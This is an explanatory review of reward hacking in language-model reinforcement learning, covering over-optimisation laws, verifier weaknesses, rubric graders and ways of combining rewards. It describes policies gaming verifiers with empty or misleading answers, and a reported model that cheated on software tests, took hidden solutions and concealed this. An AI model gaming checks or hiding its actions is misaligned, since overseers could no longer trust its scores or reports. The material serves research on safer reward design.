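Some flawed rewards worked well. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and treated the game's score as the true reward. Larger policies flew better, passed more checkpoints and scored higher on both rewards. But a few policies found a bug that held the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

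A designer could easily have missed these failures beforehand. In most of the settings, the proxy and the true reward were strongly positively correlated, even for policies that had learned to exploit the proxy. The highway reward would also have looked fine in a trial with a small policy. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller policy that people had approved. Every detector performed close to chance or worse on at least one task.

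The written reward did make the failure easier to diagnose afterwards. Anyone who sees a car parked on the ramp can read the term "average speed" and understand why, without inspecting a network. Designers can then repair the reward by replacing that one term, though the new term needs the same scrutiny.

### How far a policy can push a learned reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the equivalent failure for learned rewards. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

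They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the policy's weights alone: the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The picked answers differ from the policy's ordinary ones by a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score $R$ followed these curves:

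$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In both, $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors eat into it. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the strength of the KL penalty.) With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the best-of-$n$ curve gives:

| $d$ | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
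| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.875 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 7.5 | 56.25 | 1.875 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 |

The gold score peaks at $d = 5$, and by $d = 10$ optimisation has undone the entire gain. These coefficients are chosen for easy arithmetic, and the peak lies well beyond what Gao and colleagues tested with this method. They picked from at most 60,000 answers per prompt, which gives a KL divergence of about 10 and a $d$ of about 3.2. Reaching $d = 5$ would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further from its starting point, but it also needs a larger KL divergence for the same gain or loss, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.

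Gao and colleagues conclude from the downturn that the proxy's errors must include something other than independent, normally distributed noise. If the proxy were just the gold score plus such noise, picking answers with high proxy scores would partly select for answers whose noise happened to be positive. If the noise varied as much as the gold score, the gold score would rise by an average of only half a point for each extra proxy point, but it would keep rising. In the medical example, the overrated answer was also harmful.

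More data and larger reward models both improved the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A KL penalty raised the proxy score that a policy reached at a given KL divergence but not its gold score, so it worked much like stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues also found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. In Pan and colleagues' highway experiment, by contrast, larger policies exploited the reward and smaller ones did not. But Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, while Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters by factors of 100 to 10,000.

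Later work has mostly confirmed the shape of these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that fit a policy to preference data without a separate reward model. The formula fitted the policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Over-optimisation therefore occurs even without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not eliminate it and may have made it worse.

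Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, they prove that no method can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among answers and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of $K$ and the logarithm sets the ceiling. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further cannot raise the ceiling and risks over-optimisation. With 300,000 comparisons and a $p$ of 1%, for example, the logarithm is 8.7 and the ceiling is 4.2 times $\sigma$. Ten times as many comparisons raise the ceiling to only 4.7 times $\sigma$, a gain of 12%.

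The proof assumes that answers are independent draws from a bell curve. Real answers are not, so Aouad and colleagues also ran experiments similar to those of Gao and colleagues, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. Their square-root-of-a-logarithm law explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in performance. If the law holds more widely, designers who rely on learned rewards cannot expect extra labels alone to allow much more optimisation.

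### Rules and learned models on the same questions

The studies so far examine each kind of reward separately, but mathematics allows a direct comparison because both a program and a language model can check an answer against a reference. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 8,000 answers to questions from four training sets. GPT-4o labelled each answer right or wrong, and its labels agreed closely with human labels on a sample.

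When one of three widely used rule-based verifiers accepted an answer, the answer was correct more than 99% of the time. But the verifiers recognised only 86% of correct answers on average, and as few as 78% on the hardest set. A program may fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes", or $0.5\pi$ with 90° in geometry. The verifiers missed a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, because those models solved the harder questions, whose answers are difficult for a program to compare. On general science questions, one of the verifiers recognised only 47% of correct answers.

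Huang and colleagues then trained a policy with 7 billion parameters. With a rule alone, it averaged 55.0% on six mathematics tests. When a language model with 1.5 billion parameters rechecked every answer the rule rejected, the average rose to 57.3%, but training took about a quarter longer. The rule's false negatives therefore lowered the average by at least 2.3 points.

They next trained the small language model to verify answers. On prepared examples, the share of correct answers it recognised rose from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right rose from 68% to 73%. But it was worse as a reward. After about 450 training steps, its scores rose sharply while GPT-4o's verdicts on the same answers became much less favourable. The policy had learned to submit a single character, such as an opening bracket, or long gibberish. Even the best version of the policy, from before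 the collapse, averaged only 55.6%.

To see how common such weaknesses are, the researchers wrote 13 kinds of fake answer and tried them on many verifiers. The table shows how often three of them worked:

| Verifier | Empty symbols | Misleading opening | Explanation in place of an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small reasoning model, 1.5B | 23.6% | 21.7% | 25.5% |
| The same model after verification training | 29.5% | 35.0% | 27.6% |
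| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 18.9% | 4.5% | 37.8% |
| xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without reasoning | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Larger verifiers tend to be harder to fool, but the mathematics version of one large model was much easier to fool than the general version. The most robust verifier was a small one trained to output only a verdict. Huang and colleagues suggest that a misleading opening can steer a model's written reasoning, which a verdict-only model doesn't produce. When they used xVerify-3B, a verdict-only verifier, in training, its scores stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. A learned verifier can therefore remain reliable when used in training, but accuracy on ordinary examples is a poor way to choose one.

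The untuned model in the first row of the table accepted nearly a quarter of the empty answers, but the policy never exploited this flaw. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to find it. If so, a stronger policy might find it.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares a rule with 13 model-based verifiers on answers that are harder to compare than plain numbers. Its results also favour a general-purpose model over one fine-tuned for verification. The choice between a rule and a strong model mattered most when answers were hard to verify, and much less for competition questions with numerical answers.

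Ackermann and colleagues provide an even more direct comparison, because they trained the same two small policies on the same school mathematics questions with a rule and with a language-model judge. They also tested a remedy called gradient regularisation. The gradient measures how sharply the average reward changes when the policy's weights change slightly. Their method subtracts a multiple of its squared size from the objective:

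$$\text{expected reward} - \gamma \times \lVert\text{gradient}\rVert^2$$

The idea is that a hack is often a narrow peak in the reward. If adding a few brackets turns a 1 into a 5 from the judge without changing the meaning, at least one of the two scores must be wrong. Penalising steep gradients pushes the policy towards regions where similar answers get similar scores. Accuracy on the test questions, by the size of the policy in billions of parameters, was:

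| Training | Rule, 0.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No safeguard | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

In this experiment, the learned reward failed worse than the rule. Without a safeguard, the larger policy nearly doubled its accuracy when trained with the rule but lost almost all of it when trained with the learned judge. Even with gradient regularisation, the judge produced a worse policy than the rule did without a safeguard. However, the judge had only 1.5 billion parameters, and larger judges are harder to exploit.

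The rule-based runs had much milder problems than the collapse under the judge. The rule also rewarded correct formatting, and the smallest policy over-optimised this easy reward and became less accurate. On a harder set of questions, a policy trained without gradient regularisation kept its gains on the easiest questions after step 250, but its score on the hardest fell from 15.2% to 14.3% by step 1,000. With gradient regularisation, the policy improved on both.

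The remedy also helped with an ordinary learned reward model. With it, a policy with 3 billion parameters won 59.2% of comparisons with reference answers, against 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with no safeguard. The extra computation is small, because generating answers takes far longer than updating the weights. But the supporting theory assumes that the policy's actions vary smoothly, which words do not, and all the policies tested were small. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that their method could make reward hacking worse if the reward is wrong over a broad, flat region, as it might be in a model that overrates every warm answer.

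### Misread rubrics and incomplete rubrics

A rubric-based reward can fail in both ways, since people or models write the criteria and a network applies them. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of failure in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, once with a weak grader, GPT-4o mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models from different companies then judged the policy's answers on the same criteria.

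All three judges rejected some of the criteria that the grader had just begun to credit. With the weak grader, the rejected share, by weight, rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. Most of what the policy was newly learning by the end was therefore how to satisfy the grader. With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. These figures are conservative, because a criterion counts as wrongly credited only if all three judges reject it.

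The graders' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. They gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, for example by stating the maximum dose but not the lower limit for people with liver disease. They credited claims that an answer only implied. They also accepted text that was on the right topic but did not make the required point. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions, so a better grader reduces all three kinds of error but does not eliminate them.

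The weak grader's own scores did not show the problem, because they kept rising almost until the end of training. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how probable those answers were with and without the rubric. While the policy was actually learning to meet the criteria, the two probabilities drew closer. Under the weak grader, they stopped converging midway through training, around the time the three judges' scores peaked.

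The second problem is what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the stronger grader and had the three frontier judges compare it with the untrained one. With the rubric in hand, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the judges without a rubric scored the two policies' answers as follows:

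| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The likely reason is that it is easier to list what an answer should contain than everything that could be wrong with it. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Over training, the policy met more of the criteria for including something and slightly fewer of those for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Its answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

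A stronger grader helped here too, roughly halving the loss of overall quality on medical questions and reducing it by more on science questions, but it did not turn the loss into a gain. The evidence for the cause is correlational, since the researchers did not rewrite the rubrics and retrain. They also ran each training set-up only once and used language models as judges. Still, the result casts doubt on rubric benchmarks as proof of quality. Gunjal and colleagues measured their gains partly on HealthBench, a rubric-based benchmark, and scores on such a test could rise while answers became less accurate.

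*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a grader known biases and studies how they trigger reward hacking in training. This more controlled approach is a step towards measuring sensitivity to misspecification directly, because the experimenter knows exactly what is wrong with the reward.

An answer that consists of one bracket is obviously broken, but a long, well-organised medical answer with an extra false claim looks like an improvement to someone reading the outputs. An omission in the criteria can therefore do harm for longer before anyone notices.

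### How hard checkable rewards are to hack

The mathematics experiments support the view that a reward is hard to hack when a program checks the answer. But they cover a narrow case in which the policy can only write text and the program only compares a final answer with a reference. A policy that works on software can also run commands, read files and change the environment where the tests run.

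In June 2026, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same tools. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited faults in the testing software, extracted solutions it was not meant to see, and tried to hide what it had done.

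METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

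R&D World reports that the confidence interval for the middle figure ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, partly because leaving out the attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* also reports that leaving them out removed data for the most informative tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

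These were scores in an evaluation, and METR's work does not show what reward OpenAI used in training or whether that reward caused the cheating. But the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours shows how much a capable model can raise its score by exploiting faults in an automatic check. If a developer trained a model on such a check and counted cheating as success, training would reinforce the cheating.

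The harm from a faulty reward may also spread beyond the task. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that reward hacks learned in coding environments generalised to wider misbehaviour. A designer who measured only the lost coding performance would underestimate the harm.

The good record of rule-based rewards in mathematics depends on how little the policy can control. It can change the text of its boxed answer but not the reference answer. In a coding environment, the tests may be just as explicit and free of learned parameters, but the designers also have to secure the files, the test runner and the stored solutions, because the policy could exploit a weakness in any of them to raise its reward.

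## What new failures appear when signals are combined?

Adding a written rule to a learned reward protects the policy only if the rule has enough weight. In the medicine example, the unweighted sum of the two scores is 2.0 for the correct, friendly answer (B) and 2.6 for the very friendly answer with the wrong dose (C), so the dangerous answer ranks first. Tripling the rule's weight raises B to 4.0 and puts it first, but only until training finds answers like C that the learned model scores above 4.0.

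A fixed weight, like a fixed penalty, cannot reliably outweigh a learned score that has no upper limit and drifts during training. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) reports a run in which the average learned reward rose from under 5 to over 40. A rule weight of 40 might have kept wrong answers ranked lowest throughout that run, but it would have almost removed the learned model's influence at the start, when its scores were still useful. With that weight, the 0.8-point difference between the curt and the friendly correct answers changes their advantages by only 0.04. OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards show that adding rule and learned scores can work when designers fit the weights to the learned scores they observe, but weights that suit the scores before training may be too small by the end.

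In this example the fault is in the learned model, which would rank C first even without the rule. Other failures come from how designers combine the signals, and some can occur even when every signal is accurate.

### HERO: a learned score inside a gate

Tao and colleagues designed a gate called HERO to keep the learned score from outweighing the rule. They first tested several checkers on 750 answers, which three language models had given to 250 mathematics problems that are hard to check or to solve:

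| Checker | Correct answers it accepted (recall) | Acceptances that were right (precision) | Wrong answers it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 10.1% | 97.5% | 0.3% |
| Flexible rule, version in the training software | 68.4% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Flexible rule, separate library | 38.6% | 96.1% | 1.6% |
| Small language model trained as a verifier | 49.5% | 89.3% | 6.3% |
| Learned reward model, score of at least 1 | 91.7% | 67.7% | 46.4% |
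| Learned reward model, score of at least 7 | 62.4% | 78.5% | 18.1% |

The rules rarely accept a wrong answer but reject many correct ones. The reward model can accept nearly all the correct answers, but only with a cut-off so low that it also accepts almost half of the wrong ones.

HERO uses the rule to sort answers into two bands and the reward model to order them within each band. For each answer, let $s$ be the position of its learned score among the answers with the same verdict, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The reward is

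$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha s & \text{if the rule rejects the answer} \\ (1-\beta) + 2\beta s & \text{if the rule accepts it} \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$, the setting for questions that a rule can check, rejected answers score between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. In the medicine example this gives:

| Answer | Rule | Learned model | Plain sum | Sum with triple rule weight | HERO |
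|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, curt | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| B: correct, friendly | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.05 |
| C: wrong, very friendly | 0 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.05 |
| D: refusal | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.05 |
| A later version of C, in place of C | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.05 |

The wrong answer's reward stays at 0.05 however high its learned score rises. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking lists bounding and reshaping the reward among the remedies for over-optimisation.

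Because $s$ depends only on position within the band, HERO also discards information about the size of differences between learned scores. If the band of correct answers contains only two, with learned scores of 1.00 and 1.01, they receive 0.95 and 1.05, just as they would if the scores were 1 and 10.

Tao and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 2,000 questions that the rule could check. The table shows its average score on four easy-to-verify tests and its score on HardVerify-Math, the source of the 250 problems above:

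| Reward used in training | Easy-to-verify average | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 48.2 | 50.8 |
| Learned model alone | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Rule alone | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Weighted sum, rule weight 0.1 | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| Weighted sum, rule weight 0.5 | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Weighted sum, rule weight 0.9 | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| HERO without question weights | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

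The weighted sums of the rule and the learned model did about as well as the rule alone. The gate used the same two signals and did better on both measures. However, only three weights were tested, and a sum with better scaling might have come closer to the gate.

The full version of HERO also gives more weight to questions on which the learned scores vary widely. The published formula multiplies all of a question's rewards by the same weight. The usual advantage formula would cancel this weight when it divides by the spread of the rewards, so the implementation presumably applies the weight afterwards or skips the division. The extra 3.8 points on HardVerify-Math could be due to chance, because a score near 70% on 250 questions has a standard error of about 3 points.

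HERO's 12.2-point lead over the rule on HardVerify-Math is too large to dismiss in the same way, but it may not come entirely from combining signals. A policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter language model checking each answer against the reference scored 68.0 on HardVerify-Math, close to HERO without question weights. That policy averaged only 58.1 on the easy-to-verify tests, so the gate's advantage is clearer there.

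The gains also varied with the training questions and the starting model. After training on hard-to-verify questions, HERO scored 59.0 on HardVerify-Math, compared with 59.2 for the learned reward model alone and 58.4 for the rule alone. With a second starting model, trained on easy-to-verify questions, HERO scored 28.4, compared with 31.6 for the rule alone. HERO still had the highest average on both kinds of test for both starting models and all three training sets.

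### The collapse without the rule

Tao and colleagues also trained policies on the learned reward alone and tracked their accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. When the training questions were hard to verify, the average reward rose from under 5 to over 30 within 100 steps. Accuracy fell from about 0.75 at step 50 to under 0.2 at step 100, and was close to zero by step 150. With a mixture of questions, accuracy reached about 0.8 at step 100 and then also collapsed. With questions that the rule could check, the reward grew more slowly and accuracy settled at about 0.8.

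These curves are hard to reconcile with the paper's main results, where policies trained on the learned reward alone scored 79.6 on MATH500 after either hard-to-verify or mixed training. The main results most likely come from checkpoints saved before the collapse, since accuracy in the mixed run peaked at about 79.6. But the two runs have identical scores on all four easy-to-verify tests, which suggests a copying error or a shared checkpoint. If the researchers did choose an early checkpoint, the learned reward looks respectable in the table only because they had a reliable accuracy test and could tell when to stop training.

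The researchers labelled questions "hard-to-verify" when the rule rejected a generated solution, but some of those solutions were probably just wrong. The collapse may therefore be partly due to difficult questions, on which attempts to solve the problem rarely raise the reward, and not only to answers that a program cannot compare.

### What a gate lets through

A gate limits the damage from a bad learned score by relying completely on the rule, but the best rule in Tao and colleagues' comparison missed 31.6% of correct answers. If the rule rejects a correct answer, HERO gives it at most 0.05, while the worst accepted answer gets 0.95. A high learned score can lift the correct answer above other rejected ones but never above an accepted one. In a weighted sum, a high enough learned score could make up for the rule's mistake.

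A rule that accepts wrong answers does more damage. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes five training runs with a faulty verifier, starting from a policy that already exploited it. The verifier's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 56.2% to 97.8%. These runs used no learned reward, but gating a reward model with the same verifier would have put every successful hack in the upper band. The reward model could then have ranked the hacks against each other, but it could not have scored any of them below a correct answer that the verifier rejected.

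The bounds can also stop working when no answer passes. Suppose the policy produces only the dangerous answer C and the refusal D, and HERO gives them 0.05 and −0.05. The standard formula subtracts their mean, 0, and divides by their standard deviation, 0.05, which gives C an advantage of +1 and D −1. Training then favours the dangerous answer at full strength, although the designer allowed the learned model a range of only 0.1. The advantages would stay at ±0.05 if training skipped the division.

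Groups in which every answer fails are common on hard questions. With 8 answers and a 10% chance of success for each, all eight fail 43% of the time. Designers add a learned score partly to get a signal from such groups, but *VeriGate* (2026) warns that replacing the verifier's verdicts with learned scores for each step of a solution invites reward hacking. It proposes gating the step scores with the verifier instead.

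Ranking rejected answers seems to help in mathematics. Tao and colleagues found that learned distinctions among rejected answers mattered more than those among accepted ones. Using only the distinctions among rejected answers raised the average on easy-to-verify problems from 59.4 to 61.4 and the score on hard-to-verify problems from 62.2 to 68.4. A wrong solution with mostly sound steps may lead the policy towards a right one. In medicine, however, a warm, confident answer with the wrong dose does not move the policy closer to the right dose, so the designer of a medical reward model would need another rule that ranks a refusal above such an answer.

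In the fallback design, Zhang and colleagues used the learned score only for answers that failed the match. This design can reinforce a wrong answer even when other answers pass. In the medicine example, C's reward of 0.93 is above the group's average of 0.80, which gives C a positive advantage of about 0.43. Training therefore makes C's wrong dose more probable, even though two correct answers are available. A learned score of 4.5 would raise C's reward to 0.99.

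This danger follows from the formula, but Zhang and colleagues did not report it in their own run, which covered the training questions only once. Halving the reward for answers that fail the match would reduce the risk. C would then get 0.47 and D 0.13, the average would fall to 0.65, and C's advantage would become negative. The learned model could still rank the answers when all of them fail.

### An easy reward beside a hard one

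A policy can neglect the harder reward even when each reward is bounded. Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that each component of a summed reward is earned separately. A language model that searches for information can therefore earn points for citing sources and keeping costs down even when its answer is wrong. Because looking like a good agent is often easier than answering correctly, training may raise the easy scores while correctness falls.

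Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, analyse this problem with a small model. Suppose a policy can guess quickly or work carefully, and gets one point for a correct answer and one for a short answer. With the values from one of their calculations:

| Strategy | Correct | Short | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick guess | 10% | 100% | 1.10 |
| Careful work | 91% | 10% | 1.01 |

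Both rewards measure exactly what they should, but the quick guess earns the higher total. Li and colleagues prove that the average training dynamics in this model end with the policy always guessing, whatever it did at first. The result covers any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives more for satisfying one than for satisfying neither. It assumes that the short answer is the more reliable way to earn a point and that the policy has only three actions, one of which earns nothing.

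In the simulation, the policy first abandons the useless third action and works carefully more often. The true reward, set at 90% correctness and 10% brevity, rises at first but then falls as the policy shifts to guessing, so a short trial would again look encouraging.

Lowering the weight on brevity helps only up to a point. With a weight of $w$, guessing averages $0.1 + w$ and careful work averages $0.91 + 0.1w$, so guessing scores higher when $w$ is above 0.9. That threshold falls to 0.5 on a harder question, where careful work succeeds 55% of the time, and to 0.05 if careful work succeeds only 14.5% of the time. A single weight therefore cannot suit easy and hard questions equally well. In Li and colleagues' experiments with language models, a lower weight delayed the collapse without preventing it, and a weight that was safe for a model of one size failed for another.

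One study trained models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters on mathematics and programming. One problem was to find the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21. A small model trained only for correctness gave the right answer, 4, in 205 tokens. After training on correctness plus a reward for answers under 200 tokens, it gave only a boxed 1, which is wrong. When the second reward was for fast programs, models learned to write programs that exit immediately without solving the problem.

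The remedy is to give credit for brevity only when the answer is correct. In the small example, guessing then averages 0.20 and careful work still averages 1.01. Careful work leads by 0.81 before any brevity bonus, so no positive weight can reverse the order. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 58.1% of questions within four attempts, compared with 22.0% when trained on the plain sum. Its answers were 44% shorter than those of a policy trained only for correctness.

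Li and colleagues' method, Trust-Anchored Gating, also chooses which reward the others should depend on. It briefly trains the policy on each reward alone and picks the one that changes the policy least, on the theory that easily exploited rewards change it more. It picked the correctness reward in every setting they tested. But it would choose a broken reward that gives every answer the same score, because that would change the policy even less. Designers who already know which reward matters most can skip this step.

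### Normalising before or after the sum

The standard advantage formula causes a different failure when designers apply it to a total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, consider two answers and two rewards, each either 0 or 1. Suppose the first answer fails on both. If the second answer satisfies one reward, the totals are 0 and 1. If it satisfies both, they are 0 and 2. After normalisation, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 in both cases, so the policy gets no stronger push towards an answer that meets both goals than towards one that meets only one. (Their formula for the spread differs slightly from the one used for the group of 16, which would give −1 and +1.)

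The proposed remedy, GDPO, normalises each reward separately and then adds the results. Totals of 0 and 1 still give advantages of ±0.71, but totals of 0 and 2 now give ±1.41. A later step rescales all the advantages in the training batch together, which keeps this difference in strength.

Summing rewards before normalising them can also turn a trivial difference into a strong signal. Suppose a correct, long answer gets 1 for correctness and 0 for brevity, while a short, wrong one gets 0 and 1.02. The totals are 1 and 1.02, and dividing by their tiny spread gives the wrong answer a full positive advantage. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes this problem as noise that grows when opposing rewards shrink the shared denominator. Normalising each reward separately gives both answers a total of zero, which correctly reflects that each wins on one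 reward.

However, GDPO does not recover every signal that a sum loses. Suppose three answers score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Every total is 1, so every advantage is zero, although either reward alone would have given the policy a training signal. Under GDPO, the two sets of normalised scores are exact opposites, so with equal weights they still add up to zero, even though Liu and colleagues give this as a case that GDPO repairs. Normalising cannot determine which reward matters more, so the designer has to decide.

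Normalising the signals separately helps with drifting scales. In a group of 16 answers, no two normalised learned scores can differ by more than about 5.7, however large the raw scores become. A pass and a fail always differ by at least 2 after normalisation, so a rule weight of 3 keeps every accepted answer above every rejected one. Equal weights don't guarantee this. In the four-answer medicine example, they rank B first at the original scores, but if C's learned score rises to 40, C overtakes B, with 0.73 against 0.48.

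Dividing each reward by its own spread can also give too much weight to small differences. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper about training agents for dementia care, uses GDPO as a comparison method and notes that a reward that varies little but consistently, such as one for safety violations, gets large normalised advantages. This is useful if the small differences are real and harmful if they are noise. The paper also criticises GDPO for treating safety as one of five rewards, since the other four together can outweigh it.

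In one of several tests, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use software tools. Normalising the rewards separately raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the spread would help with the two-answer case, but in this test it left accuracy at 29.3% and correct formatting at 0%. Skipping the division would also keep HERO's bounds intact when every answer fails, but a designer who skips it for that reason should check that the policy still learns every reward.

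Their mathematics experiments show that normalising and giving priority solve different problems. They rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for correct answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens. The results on AIME, the competition used to test DeepSeek-R1, were:

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Rewards summed, then normalised | 50.2% | 2.1% |
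| Rewards normalised separately | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Length credit only for correct answers, summed first | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Length credit only for correct answers, normalised separately | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Without the condition on length credit, both methods made the model less accurate than before training. In about the first 100 steps of a similar run with a smaller model, both methods reached nearly the full length reward while correctness fell. Li and colleagues likewise found that separate normalisation collapsed in the same way as a plain sum. Of the four versions in the table, only the one that combined the condition with separate normalisation improved accuracy.

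The condition also made it easier for a designer to trade some brevity for accuracy by adjusting the length weight. Without the condition, cutting the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many AIME answers ran over the limit, and the effect became clear only at 0.25. With it, lowering the weight steadily increased the share of answers over the limit.

### Signals that measure the same thing

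Designers may add a second reward model to reduce the influence of the first one's mistakes. If both models share a bias, adding their scores amplifies it. In the medicine example, triple weight on the rule puts B ahead of C by 4.0 to 2.6. Suppose a second learned model also rewards warmth and gives B 0.9 and C 2.5. The totals become 4.9 for B and 5.1 for C, so C, the dangerous answer, ranks first again. Averaging the two learned scores before adding the rule gives B 3.95 and C 2.55. This prevents double counting but does not remove the shared bias.

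Correlation also changes how far designers can safely train. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward was METEOR, a formula that compares a reply's wording with that of a reference reply. The other came from a trained classifier that checked whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers used a separate average of text quality and diversity measures as a stand-in for the true objective.

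They first trained policies on each reward alone. In both cases the separate measure rose and then fell, as is typical of over-optimisation. They call the reward value at the peak the proxy point. When they fitted a surface to the data for both rewards together, it peaked at a different pair of values. A designer who set each reward's limit by testing it alone would therefore have used the wrong limits for the combination.

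Their remedy gives every component its own target $\theta_i$ and keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model:

$$\text{minimise } D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{average of } r_i = \theta_i \text{ for every } i$$

As in Safe RLHF, the algorithm learns a multiplier for each condition. Here a multiplier can become negative, so training pushes a reward back down once it passes its target. For example, if the target for METEOR is 0.22, training does not reward the policy for scoring higher.

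This version and one that set only minimum values for the rewards scored highest on the separate measure, ahead of a fixed weighted sum. To make the comparison fair, Moskovitz and colleagues chose the best fixed weights from ten runs, the same number they used to find the targets. When they trained three times as long as planned, the version with exact targets was also more stable than the fixed sum. Targets set 10% too high led to over-optimisation, and those set 10% too low made the policy level off early. Targets that accounted for the correlation between rewards worked better than targets found one reward at a time.

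With this method, designers need a measure close to the true objective to locate the peak. Moskovitz and colleagues avoided repeated training runs by searching for targets within a single run, but the search still uses that measure. Their experiment covers one small model and two rewards, and it relies on automatic text measures, which are a weak substitute for human judgement.

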